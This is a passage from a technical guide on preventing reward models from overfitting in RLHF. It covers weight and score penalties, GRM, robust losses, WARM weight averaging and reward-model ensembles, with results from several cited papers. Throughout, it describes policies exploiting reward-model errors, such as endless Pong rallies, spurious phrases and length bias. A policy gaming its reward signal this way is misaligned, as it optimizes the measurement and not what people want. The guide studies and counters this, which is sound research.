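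Dropout sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero at each training step and scales up the rest, so the network cannot rely on any one of them. It adds almost no compute. But the two responses in a comparison usually get different random zeros, so even identical responses receive different scores during training. At a high dropout rate, this noise can be larger than the score difference between two responses of similar quality.

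Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the only restriction here that saves memory. It freezes a weight matrix and learns a correction to it, (a/r) × BA, where B has r columns, A has r rows and a is a scaling constant. A lower rank r allows changes in fewer independent directions but does not limit how large those changes are, so a low-rank model trained for too long can still become overconfident.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, used LoRA with a rank of 32, an alpha of 64, a dropout rate of 0.05 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The validation loss levelled off in the second epoch, and a third brought no improvement. When they trained all the weights of a larger model, they stopped after one epoch because they considered full training more prone to overfitting. These settings are a sensible starting point, although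 they did not compare different ranks.

The strictest version freezes the whole model and trains only the reward head, the small network that turns the language model's internal features into a score. Yang and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning of a model with 2 billion parameters. The last three columns give percentage accuracy.

| Training comparisons | Language model | Training source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
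|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Fine-tuned | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |

Freezing prevents most memorization, but training the frozen model on fifty times as much data barely improved it. The frozen model clearly beat the fine-tuned one only on HHH-Alignment with 8,000 training comparisons. HHH-Alignment has only about 220 comparisons, so the 3.7-point gap amounts to roughly eight of them. Freezing is worth considering only for very small datasets.

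### Setting the strength from the ratio of two losses

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave an unusually explicit rule for tuning a weight penalty. Their small reward models learned from comparisons of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The recipe had three parts:

1. Train each of several reward models, normally three, on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement.
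2. Hold out a fraction 1/e of the data, about 37%, to validate each model. This is also the share that sampling with replacement leaves out on average.
3. Adjust the penalty on squared weights to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

If the training loss is 0.40 and the validation loss is 0.68, the ratio of validation to training loss is 1.7 and the penalty should rise. If the validation loss is instead 0.42, the ratio is 1.05 and the penalty should fall, because the model is probably underfitting.

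Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. The training loss therefore cannot fall below 0.05, even for a model that has memorized every training example. This floor kept the ratio stable. Without it, the ratio can grow enormously as the training loss approaches zero.

These models needed strong regularization because they were trained on the same data so many times. In the Atari games, the team trained the reward model for 200 epochs on an initial set of about 500 comparisons before the policy started learning. The team also used a dropout rate of 0.5, ten times the rate in Yang's recipe.

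Christiano and colleagues also ran versions with dropout but no weight penalty. They showed the results only as learning curves and drew no conclusion from them in the text. They did highlight a problem with taking all the comparisons from the start of training. In Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had not been trained on comparisons of the later, more skilled play, and a weight penalty cannot supply that information.

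The ratio is still a useful check for language models, with three precautions:

- The training loss has to come from comparisons that the model has already trained on. In the first epoch, the loss that training software reports for each batch comes from comparisons the model has not yet seen, so the ratio stays near 1 however much the model memorizes. Rescoring a fixed sample of 2,000 earlier comparisons avoids this.
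- Both losses should use the original labels. With label smoothing at ε = 0.1, the smoothed loss cannot fall below 0.33, which pushes the ratio towards 1.
- Since weight decay barely acts in a short run, the response to a high ratio should be a lower learning rate, fewer epochs or a lower LoRA rank.

The range from 1.1 to 1.5 came from tiny networks, and nobody seems to have established an equivalent range for language models. The ratio also measures only memorization, so a low ratio does not protect against overoptimization.

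### Keeping the language-modelling head

Early in training, the errors of the randomly initialized reward head send largely arbitrary corrections back into the language model and can distort features that pretraining had made useful. Yang and colleagues designed their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) to prevent this. An ordinary reward model discards the output layer that predicts the next token. GRM keeps it alongside the reward head, and both read the same hidden states, the vectors of numbers that the network computes from the text. The combined objective is

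(1 − α) × Bradley-Terry loss + α × text-generation loss.

The simplest text-generation loss, which the team adopted as its default, raises the probability of the preferred response:

−log σ(β log π(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the language-modelling head gives to preferred response y, and β is 0.1. The hidden states must now support both scoring and writing, so training cannot easily reshape them around a shortcut that helps only with scoring.

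Yang and colleagues arrived at this loss through an adversarial argument. Suppose a hostile policy searches for responses that the reward model overrates. A robust reward model should fit the comparisons while leaving that policy little to gain, so it minimizes

Bradley-Terry loss + γ × max J(π),

where J(π) is the policy's average score minus β times its KL divergence from a reference model, and γ sets the weight of the adversary.

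The best policy for a given reward model is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β), the same solution as in ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Call it π*, and let Z(x) be the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

and the most the adversary can achieve is the average of β log Z(x).

The next step fixes the zero point of the scores by assuming they average zero over some set of calibration responses. Averaging the formula over that set shows that β log Z(x) equals, on average, −β times the log ratio of π* to π_ref. Reducing the adversary's gain therefore means making the calibration responses more likely under π*. If these are the preferred responses in the dataset, reducing the gain amounts to minimizing an ordinary language-modelling loss on them. This loss raises the scores of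 the preferred responses relative to everything else the reference model could write, including responses that nobody has compared.

The derivation also rewrites part of the Bradley-Terry loss in terms of π*, which gives the DPO loss. This changes only the notation, so it adds no new constraint at this stage.

So far, the scores fully determine π*. GRM relaxes this link by replacing π* with the separate language-modelling head, which shares hidden states with the reward head but whose probabilities no longer have to match the scores. The reward head could give an absurd response a very high score while the language-modelling head still predicted text well, and the text-generation loss would not rise. The adversarial argument is therefore a reason to try this loss, but it does not guarantee that the trained reward model withstands an adversary. Yang and colleagues considered keeping the link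 but rejected it because Z(x), a sum over every response the model could write, is inefficient to compute.

Preserving features more plausibly explains GRM's results. With only 8,000 training comparisons, GRM scored 71.9% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 65.1% for the fine-tuned model and 68.8% for the frozen one. It also did best on the other two tests, by about 2 to 3 points. A later section compares GRM with smoothing and ensembles on larger datasets.

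GRM adds little computation to training. The language-modelling head computes token probabilities for the preferred responses, and a team can discard it after training, so scoring takes the same computation as before. Yang and colleagues also tried the DPO loss as the text-generation loss. This requires keeping the reference model in memory, and with 40,000 comparisons it worked less well than the simpler loss.

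The strength α was 0.01 for a reward head with two layers and 0.001 for a single linear layer. Even these small values have an effect because the text-generation loss is large. If a preferred response has 200 tokens with an average negative log probability of 1 per token, log π is −200 and the loss is about 20. At α = 0.01, this loss adds 0.2 to the total, next to a Bradley-Terry loss of perhaps 0.6. A 1,000-token response adds 1.0, which would outweigh the Bradley-Terry loss. For much longer responses, it therefore makes sense to try a smaller α, or to divide the log probability by the number of tokens and retune α.

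### Pulling the scores towards zero

The simplest penalty on scores is the average of their squares, which directly discourages large scores and hence large margins. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used a penalty of this kind, together with noise on the inputs and an adaptive weight penalty, because it had only a few thousand pairs of clips.

Other penalties act on sums of scores. For example, in a batch of two comparisons, the responses might score 6 and 4 in one and −4 and −6 in the other. A per-pair penalty squares the sum of each pair, which gives 100 for both. A per-batch penalty squares the sum over the whole batch, which is zero here, so it does not penalize these scores.

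A per-pair penalty has an awkward side effect. Suppose that the scores of different responses to a prompt have mean μ and variance v, and that a pair consists of two independent draws. The expected squared sum is

4μ² + 2v.

The first term only fixes the prompt's zero point, but the second penalizes differences between responses, which the model needs in order to rank them. A model that has memorized a pair can avoid the penalty entirely by placing the two scores equally far above and below zero, no matter how large the margin. So the penalty restrains the general patterns a model has learned more than the pairs it has memorized.

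A per-batch penalty interferes less with ranking because it pushes every score in the batch in the same direction and by the same amount, in proportion to the batch total. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposed this version. It argues that the Bradley-Terry loss keeps widening margins partly by making some hidden-state vectors much longer than others, and that these lengths become unreliable on unfamiliar text. The paper's gradient formula contains each response's own score, which would fit a penalty on squared scores but not one on the batch total. When reproducing the method, it is therefore safer to implement the loss and let the software derive the gradient.

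Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 prompts with two responses each, labelled by a gold reward model. The responses came from 17 language models. Four test sets then varied what was new:

- other responses by the same language models to the training prompts
- responses by the same language models to new prompts
- responses by four new language models to the training prompts
- responses by the new language models to new prompts

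The team reported accuracy for the first test set and Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, for the others. The table shows τ as accuracy on pairs, (1 + τ)/2. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy without the penalty, then with it at λ = 0.001.

| Reward model | Nothing new | New prompts | New language models | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 81.3 → 81.3 | 80.8 → 81.0 | 75.6 → 76.2 | 75.3 → 76.0 |
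| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 84.2 → 84.2 | 84.2 → 84.2 | 78.0 → 78.1 | 77.8 → 77.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.8 → 84.9 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 81.0 → 82.0 | 80.5 → 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 85.0 → 85.4 | 85.3 → 86.0 | 79.6 → 80.0 | 79.4 → 80.5 |

The ordinary reward models lost less than 1 point on new prompts. They lost another 3.5 to 6.4 points when the responses to those prompts came from new language models, and the penalty recovered at most 1.2 of those points. The gains are consistent but small, and training on responses from a wider range of language models would probably help more.

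Two other losses in the experiment support the idea that the lengths of the hidden states matter. One, which should spread the lengths further apart, did worse than ordinary training on every test. The other, which removes the effect of length, did even worse, so the lengths evidently carry some useful information.

Hong and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a public preference dataset and tested it on RM-Bench. In this benchmark, the more attractive style belongs to the worse response in hard comparisons and to the better response in easy ones.

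| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The penalty raised accuracy where style was misleading and lowered it where style was helpful, as one would expect if the model relied less on style. It did not make the reward model more accurate overall, but it can still be worthwhile because a policy can easily learn to imitate an attractive style. The model with λ = 0 was another team's published checkpoint, so its training may have differed in other ways, but the trend also holds among the three models that Hong and colleagues trained.

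It is unclear why the penalty has this effect, since shifting all scores in a batch equally changes no ranking. One clue is the effective rank of the hidden states, roughly the number of independent directions they use. The ordinary model's effective rank was 23 on the training data and 34 on RM-Bench. With the penalty, it was about 33 on both, which suggests that training specialized the features less.

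The team then trained policies of 1.5 billion parameters. With a 3-billion-parameter reward model, the gold score kept rising in the second half of training with the penalty but stagnated without it. With the 8-billion-parameter models, the penalty made responses 39% shorter and raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, from 8.4% to 9.0%. The paper's abstract calls this a 7% increase, which is correct only in relative terms. The win rates are too close to show a real improvement, but matching the ordinary policy with much shorter answers is useful.

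### An ablation without any gain

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, tested a per-pair penalty on a 7-billion-parameter reward model for images and text, trained on about 200,000 comparisons. Results generally got worse as they raised λ from 0 to 0.1, and their final model used no penalty.

This conflicts less with the results of Hong and colleagues than it seems to. The per-pair penalty also penalizes the variance among responses, and Zhang and colleagues tested λ at up to ten times the highest value in the RM-Bench experiment. Hong and colleagues found no gain in overall benchmark accuracy either, but they did find gains in comparisons with new language models, in hard comparisons and in policy training. The two studies used different kinds of data, so they cannot show whether the per-batch version is better in general.

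Zhang and colleagues also tried length normalization, which divides each score by the logarithm of the response's length plus one to stop the reward model from favouring long responses. On its own, length normalization did not improve on ordinary training.

The effect of the division depends on the sign of the score, which is probably a problem. Suppose two responses of 100 and 1,000 tokens both have a raw score of 2. Division gives 0.43 and 0.29, so the shorter one ranks higher. If both raw scores are −2, it gives −0.43 and −0.29, so the longer one ranks higher. Since the zero point is arbitrary, the method can favour either length. The model can learn to compensate because the division takes place during training, but only by undoing part of the correction.

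Score penalties add almost no compute, so testing one takes a single extra training run. A per-batch penalty with λ = 0.001 is a reasonable first choice. The batch size should be held fixed because the batch total depends on it. The five-seed experiment by Coste and colleagues suggests that validation loss is a poor basis for choosing λ. The best-of-n curve and accuracy on comparisons where the worse response is longer or better formatted should be more informative. If the only aim is a convenient zero point, shifting the scores after training is enough.

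### Penalizing different scores for the same meaning

Large scores do no harm if they are right, so another approach penalizes a specific error, which is giving a response and its paraphrase different scores. *reWordBench* (2025), which tests reward models on altered versions of benchmark inputs, describes training a reward model with this penalty, at a strength of 10, on HelpSteer2, a dataset of open-ended conversations.

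The penalty made accuracy more stable under the alterations, including some very unlike paraphrasing. A language-model judge also preferred responses obtained with this reward model to those obtained with an ordinary one. Robustness did not improve on safety prompts, presumably because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples. A team should therefore include paraphrases from every domain where the reward model will be used.

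This penalty takes more work than the others because it requires generating paraphrases. If every response has one, the reward model processes twice as much text in training. Developers also have to weigh stability against accuracy, since a model that gives every response the same score is perfectly stable but can't rank responses.

### Training on the worst-case mix of comparisons

A distributionally robust loss prepares the reward model for a different mix of data by giving more weight to the comparisons where the model's loss is highest. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, minimize the highest loss that can result from reweighting the training data within a distance ρ of the original distribution. For each batch, the algorithm finds the weights that maximize the loss, then takes an ordinary training step using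 those weights.

Their main measure of distance is total variation, half the sum of the absolute changes in weight. Under this measure, the worst case moves a total weight of ρ from the comparisons with the lowest losses to the one with the highest. In a batch of 64, each comparison normally has a weight of 1/64, or about 0.016. At ρ = 0.1, the six comparisons with the lowest losses have no weight left, and the weight of the one with the highest loss rises to 0.116, more than seven times its normal value.

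Mandal and colleagues trained models of 2 and 7 billion parameters and tested them on data from other sources. The robust loss improved the reward models' average accuracy, with marked gains on some tasks, such as reasoning.

The robust loss is risky with noisy labels. If 10% of labels are wrong, nearly every batch of 64 contains at least one, and a reward model that has learned the right preference has a high loss on these mislabeled comparisons. The robust loss gives the most weight to annotators' mistakes, whereas the noise corrections in the previous section reduce their influence. Combining the two makes little sense, and it is better to clean the labels before trying the robust loss. An alternative distance, based on squared changes in weight, spreads the extra weight over all the difficult comparisons, so a single wrong label has less influence.

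A cautious starting value for ρ is 1 divided by the batch size, which doubles the weight of the hardest comparison and removes the easiest. The team can then raise ρ as long as accuracy on comparisons from a new source improves. The best value will probably be lower when labels are noisier. Finding the weights requires little more than sorting the losses, but the method works better with large batches. In the theoretical analysis, which assumes a linear reward model, the bound on the error from using batches instead of the full dataset is proportional to √(log n / n) for batch size n, so going from 64 to 512 comparisons cuts it by a little more than half.

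The algorithm can only reweight comparisons already in the dataset. If the data contains some reasoning prompts, the algorithm can prepare a reward model for a use where they are more common, but it cannot train the reward model on the strange, high-scoring responses that a policy produces during optimization.

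## Averaging the weights of several reward models

Weight averaging combines several reward models trained on the same comparisons into one model by averaging each parameter across them. The averaged model should keep what all the runs learned in common and weaken the mistakes that only one run made. Scoring a response with it takes the same compute as with an ordinary reward model, whereas a prediction ensemble requires running every member.

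### The WARM procedure

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, introduced this method for reward models. It has four steps:

1. Take one pretrained language model and fine-tune it on examples of the task, such as good summaries.
2. Freeze this model and train only a linear output layer on the comparisons (linear probing).
3. Start M training runs from the same model and the same output layer. Each run sees the comparisons in a different order and uses slightly different settings.
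4. Add up the final weights of the M runs and divide by M.

The linear probe avoids the disruption that a random output layer causes early in training, so the runs stay closer to their common starting point.

The runs in step 3 used learning rates of 10⁻⁵, 4 × 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴ and dropout rates of 0.05 or 0.1. The runs have to differ enough to make different mistakes, but not so much that averaging their weights stops working. For more variety, the team also tried starting the runs from different checkpoints of the fine-tuning in step 1, saved after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 training steps.

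Averaging weights requires extra compute only for training. Training a reward model with 8 billion parameters six times, for one epoch each, takes about half as much compute as one of the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues. A team that has already tried several learning rates may have suitable checkpoints saved.

### Averaging works only for related models

It is surprising that averaging works at all, because neural networks can store the same knowledge in different places. Suppose a reward model has two internal units. Unit 1 measures accuracy, unit 2 measures rambling, and the score is unit 1 minus unit 2. A second model has the same units in swapped positions, so its score is unit 2 minus unit 1. The two models give every response the same score, but the output weights are 1 and −1 in the first model and −1 and 1 in the second. These weights average to zero, so the averaged model scores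 every response 0.

Models pretrained separately have this problem throughout. Fine-tuning runs that start from one pretrained model mostly avoid it, because the units begin in the same places and training moves the weights only a little. Networks trained from scratch diverge too far to be averaged, even when they start from identical random weights.

The property that makes averaging possible is called linear mode connectivity. Write φ₁ and φ₂ for the weights of two reward models, and Acc for accuracy on a test set. Ramé and colleagues count the models as connected if, for every t between 0 and 1,

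Acc((1 − t)φ₁ + tφ₂) ≥ (1 − t) Acc(φ₁) + t Acc(φ₂).

If the two models have accuracies of 76.0% and 75.6%, for example, the model halfway between them needs to reach at least 75.8%, the mean of the two. A team can check this in minutes by averaging the weights of each pair of runs and scoring held-out comparisons with the result. A run whose averages fall clearly below the mean accuracy of their pairs should be left out.

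When the weights are close together, their average approximates a prediction ensemble. Let φ̄ be the average of the weights φᵢ, and g the gradient of a response's score with respect to the weights, taken at φ̄. Then

r(φᵢ) ≈ r(φ̄) + g · (φᵢ − φ̄).

The differences φᵢ − φ̄ add up to zero over the M runs, so the last term vanishes when we average both sides. The average of the M scores is therefore about equal to the score of the averaged model.

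### What happens to features that only some runs learn

This approximation leaves out small differences between the two methods. Ramé and colleagues explain the differences with a simplified model in which each run learns a given feature of the responses with probability p. Let f be 1 if a run learns the feature and 0 if not, and let s be the feature's strength.

A feature has to pass through two layers to affect the score. The first layer must extract it, and the output layer must give it a weight. Each of these contributes a factor of f, so the feature adds f × f × s to the score of a single run. Since f is 0 or 1, this is just f × s. An ensemble averages the finished scores, and over many runs the feature's contribution becomes

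p × s.

Weight averaging averages each layer separately. The averaged first layer extracts the feature at a strength of p, and the averaged output layer gives it a weight of p. The contribution is then

p × p × s = p² × s.

Suppose 90% of runs learn to reward summaries that cover the main point of a post, and 20% learn to reward a phrase that happened to appear in winning summaries. If both features are equally strong in the runs that learn them, an ensemble scales them by 0.9 and 0.2, a ratio of 4.5. Weight averaging scales them by 0.81 and 0.04, a ratio of about 20.

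The difference can change which response scores higher. If one summary covers the main point and a worse one contains five such phrases, the ensemble's margin for the better summary is 0.9 − 5 × 0.2 = −0.1, so the worse summary wins. With the averaged model, the margin is 0.81 − 5 × 0.04 = 0.61, which puts the better summary ahead.

These figures assume infinitely many runs. With M runs, the expected contribution is p² + p(1 − p)/M, times s.

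| Runs averaged | Weight at p = 0.9 | Weight at p = 0.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 7.1 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 14.6 |
| Infinitely many | 0.81 | 0.04 | 20.3 |

The derivation also makes other strong assumptions, including that the features don't overlap, that they contain little noise, and that a run learns each feature completely or not at all. It assumes unlimited training data, so that every output layer is the best one for the features its run has learned. The network also has only two layers. Ramé and colleagues suggest that with L layers a feature's weight would be p to the power L, but at 24 layers even a feature with p = 0.9 would then have a weight of only 0.08. Real averaged models keep their accuracy, so the formula is better used as a reason to expect less memorization than as an estimate of how much less.

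A rarely learned feature can also be useful. If only a fifth of runs learn to notice a subtle factual error, weight averaging suppresses that skill as strongly as it suppresses the chance phrase.

### Accuracy on new summaries and corrupted labels

Ramé and colleagues tested the method on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summarization data. Their reward models were small models from Google's PaLM family. They labeled the data by prompting a much larger PaLM model to reason about each pair of summaries before choosing one. For an out-of-distribution test, they collected 92,000 comparisons of summaries by other PaLM models, some only pretrained and others also trained with reinforcement learning.

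The gains in accuracy were small. In the tests with pairs of reward models, the single models, their weight averages and their ensembles were all between about 75.8% and 76.5% accurate on the new summaries. Averaging up to ten models did not raise accuracy above about 77%. With 92,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points, so a gain of half a point is probably real.

However, the model selection slightly favours weight averaging. The team trained ten reward models, ranked them by accuracy on this same out-of-distribution test set, and averaged the weights of the best two, the best six or all ten.

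In a second experiment, the team reversed 25% of the training labels. The table gives approximate results for one pair of reward models trained on these labels. On the reversed comparisons, accuracy is the share where a model agrees with the wrong label, so lower is better.

| Comparisons | Accuracy of all models | Weight average compared with ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Training, reversed labels | 45–49% | Lower |
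| Training, correct labels | 89–90% | Slightly lower |
| Held out, same source | 77–78% | Similar or higher |
| New summaries | 71–72% | Higher |

The pattern fits the idea that weight averaging memorizes less than an ensemble, but much of the memorization remained. A model that ranked 77% of pairs correctly and had learned nothing from the reversed labels would have agreed with only 23% of those labels. Across several pairs of models, the weight average's rate of agreement with the reversed labels was at most about 6 percentage points lower than the ensemble's. On the new summaries, the corruption lowered accuracy by about 5 points, and averaging two models recovered less than 1 point.

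These models also repeated their training data unusually often, which gave them more opportunity to memorize it. Each trained for 10,000 steps in batches of 128, or 1.28 million comparisons, on a dataset of about 123,000 posts, which is probably ten or more epochs. A reward model trained for one epoch memorizes less, so averaging may help it less.

### How small accuracy gains led to a 79.4% win rate

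The effect on policies was much larger. In best-of-n sampling with up to 1,000 summaries per prompt, the weight average of six models selected better summaries than the weight average of two, which beat an ensemble of two and the best single models. The summaries selected by the six-model average won up to 92.5% of comparisons against randomly chosen ones.

The team then used reinforcement learning to train policies against each reward model. A larger PaLM reward model, which ranked 80.1% of the new summaries correctly, served as the gold reward model. With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then collapsed. With a weight average of two, it peaked higher and collapsed later, and with an average of six, it peaked higher still and collapsed even later. The ensemble of two did clearly worse than the weight average of two. Ramé and colleagues did not test larger ensembles, because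 of the compute they require, so the results do not show how a weight average of six compares with an ensemble of six.

The 79.4% win rate in the paper's abstract comes from comparing the summaries of two policies. The winning policy had trained for 3,500 steps against the average of six reward models, and the other for 3,000 steps against the most accurate single reward model. The large PaLM model that labelled the training data also judged this comparison.

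This figure depends on when each run stopped, and no people judged the summaries. Because the same model was both annotator and judge, its own biases also count as quality. Earlier work found that labels produced this way agree with people's about as well as people agree with each other, but agreement on ordinary summaries is little evidence of agreement on the odd ones that a policy writes after thousands of steps.

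An accuracy gain of less than a percentage point can accompany a much better policy, because optimization can exploit rare errors that hardly affect accuracy. Suppose that one of six runs overrates a strange kind of summary by 3 points and the other five do not. A policy trained against the faulty run alone could end up producing mostly summaries of that kind. An ensemble that takes the mean of the six rewards overrates them by 0.5 points, while in the simplified model the weight average overrates them by 3/36, or about 0.08 points.

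Averaging ten models delayed the collapse further than averaging six but did not raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect their selection procedure is the reason, because the last four models added were the least accurate. Their accuracy tests support this, since adding models from best to worst worked better than the reverse. They suggest a greedy procedure instead, which adds a model only if it improves the average. Diminishing returns may also contribute. In the table above, going from two runs to six raises the ratio between common and rare features from 7.1 to 12.4, but going from six to ten raises it only to 14.6. Four to six good runs are therefore a sensible target.

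The best KL penalty was lower for the averaged model than for a single one, because the policy could move further before its quality fell. A team that replaces a single reward model with an averaged one but keeps the old penalty may gain little. It should put the two models' scores on a common scale and then try a weaker penalty.

### Averaging checkpoints from a single run

Averaging several checkpoints from one training run requires no extra training. Ramé and colleagues tried this with checkpoints from steps 8,000 and 10,000, and the gain was smaller than from averaging models from two separate runs. Early checkpoints are less accurate, and late ones are too similar for averaging to cancel their errors.

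Yu and Choi (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging*, tried to improve on a plain average by giving more weight to checkpoints with a lower training loss. They fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter language models with LoRA and averaged up to ten checkpoints from each run. The best average beat the final checkpoint by 1.76% on mathematics benchmarks and by 0.99% on tests of toxicity and truthfulness. They chose the best of many combinations using the same benchmarks, so the true gains are probably smaller. They did not test reward models. For a reward model, training loss is a doubtful basis for the averaging weights because memorizing the training data lowers it. Held-out accuracy or loss would be safer.

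Averaging LoRA checkpoints from different runs can fail if the factors B and A are averaged separately. Each correction is a product BA, which equals (−B)(−A), so if one run ends with B and A and another with −B and −A, both averages are zero. The safe method is to multiply out each correction, add it to the pretrained weights, and average the results. Within a single run the factors change gradually, so this is less of a problem.

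### Training several experts and merging them

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, get their variety from inside a single model. A transformer alternates between attention layers and feed-forward layers. Their method works as follows:

1. Copy each feed-forward layer of the fine-tuned language model eight times. The copies are called experts.
2. Train on the comparisons. One shared expert processes every token with a weight of 0.75, and a small router divides the remaining 0.25 among two, four or six of the other seven.
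3. Average the eight experts into one feed-forward layer. The shared expert keeps its weight of 0.75, and a further 1,000 comparisons from the training set determine how the others divide the rest.

The merged model has the size and speed of an ordinary reward model. It consists mostly of the shared expert, since each of the other seven has an average weight of only 3.6%. The final tuning probably changes little, because it starts from equal weights and takes at most 200 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. With a standard optimizer, that would change the ratio between any two experts' weights by no more than about 4%.

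Fu and Xue compared the method with a WARM-style average of three reward models and with ensembles of four. All used TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and a gold reward model with 13 billion. During PPO training, the versions that used four or six experts per token generally reached higher gold scores than either alternative. Their gold scores still fell after peaking but ended well above that of an ordinary reward model.

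One reason to doubt how far this result extends is that the ordinary reward models in these experiments were very weak, as the percentage accuracies for two other base models show. HH-Harmless and HH-Helpful are the two halves of HH-RLHF, and WebGPT contains comparisons of answers to questions.

| Base model | Reward model | HH-Harmless | HH-Helpful | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Ordinary | 38.6 | 65.8 | 57.2 |
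| Qwen2.5 0.5B | UMM-RM, six experts | 50.8 | 67.2 | 58.4 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Ordinary | 48.0 | 44.6 | 50.8 |
| Pythia 1.4B | UMM-RM, six experts | 55.2 | 54.8 | 57.8 |

Random guessing gets 50%, so three of the six results for ordinary reward models are below chance. The largest gain, 12.2 points, only brings the model up to chance. Training ran for three epochs at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the rate that worked best for the larger models in the sweep by Malik and colleagues, so the ordinary models may have overfitted. With a better recipe, the advantage of averaging might be much smaller.

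The evidence for the merging step is mixed. With six experts per token, the merged model's gold score reached a higher peak but then declined, while the unmerged model's generally kept rising. The results also depended on the shared expert's weight. A weight of 0.75 gave the highest peak, 0.5 gave the highest final score, and at 0.1 the gold score fell while the reward model's own score rose. UMM-RM is worth following, but for a team that can already average several ordinary runs, it is not yet a better default than doing so.

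### Released models that use averaged reward models

Several developers have used weight-averaged reward models in released systems. The clearest case is Google's Gemma 3 family of open models, whose reinforcement learning used an improved version of WARM, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback supplied some of the rewards, and the rest came from running code and checking answers to mathematics problems. The report does not separate the effect of averaging from that of the other changes.

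Meta had adopted a similar practice a year earlier. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes averaging models from runs with different data or settings at each stage after pretraining, including reward modelling. The team behind the Compass-V2 language model averaged four 14-billion-parameter reward models trained with different numbers of epochs (one or two), learning rates (3 or 4 × 10⁻⁶) and learning-rate schedules. Many teams run a similar sweep anyway. The *Compass-V2 Technical Report* (2025) also warns that some reward models with high RewardBench scores did poorly in the team's own tests, so the team chose its final model partly by best-of-n accuracy on mathematics problems.

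INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a public reward model that infly released in December 2024, allows a rare direct comparison between an averaged model and the models it was made from. It is the plain average of two models with 70 billion parameters, which scored 94.3 and 94.4 on RewardBench. The average scored 95.1. It was at least as good as either model on chat, difficult chat and reasoning, but on safety it scored 93.6, between the two models' 94.6 and 93.0. The overall gain of 0.7 points over the better of the two is about what the summarization experiments suggest, and it put the averaged model first on the leaderboard at the time.

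This record shows that weight averaging is practical at large scale, but not how much it improves the final policy. Its role may also have changed since, as *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which covers later Google models, emphasizes rewards that a program can verify and rewards from generative models. Developers can also average the weights of generative reward models if the models share the same pretraining.

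### A bias that every run shares

Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that averaging does not remove biases that all the runs learned. If every reward model relies mainly on the length of a summary, their average will too.

The simplified model suggests that weight averaging can make such a bias relatively stronger. Suppose that every run learns to prefer longer summaries (p = 1), but only half learn to check them against the original post (p = 0.5). In an ensemble, length has twice as much influence as checking. With weight averaging, it has four times as much, because p² is 1 for length and 0.25 for checking. A team can test for this by comparing the averaged model with its individual members on pairs in which the longer response is worse. If accuracy on those pairs falls, the averaged model is favouring a shared shortcut, even if overall accuracy has risen.

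Averaging the weights also loses one advantage of a prediction ensemble, which is that it shows when its members disagree. A team can recover some of this information by keeping the individual models and occasionally using them to score a sample of the policy's outputs. Growing disagreement suggests that the policy's outputs have become unlike the reward models' training data. Agreement is less informative, because models with the same bias will overrate the same responses.

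As an extension, Ramé and colleagues propose averaging reward models trained on labels from different groups of annotators. This could weaken a preference that only one group has, but it would not reduce a bias toward longer answers if every group prefers them.

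## Combining the scores of several reward models

In a prediction ensemble, each reward model scores the response separately, and a rule combines the scores into one reward. Unlike weight averaging, this makes it possible to lower the reward for responses on which the models disagree. The benefit depends on whether the models make different mistakes, and reward models trained from the same pretrained model on the same dataset often make the same ones.

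### The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

Suppose k reward models give a response the scores r₁ to rₖ, with mean r̄. Researchers mostly use three rules:

- the mean, r̄
- the minimum, which is the lowest of the k scores
- the penalized mean, r̄ − λ × variance, where the variance is the average of (rᵢ − r̄)² over the members and λ sets the strength of the penalty

The table applies them to three responses, with five reward models and λ = 0.5.

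| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Penalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 0.004 | 1.998 |
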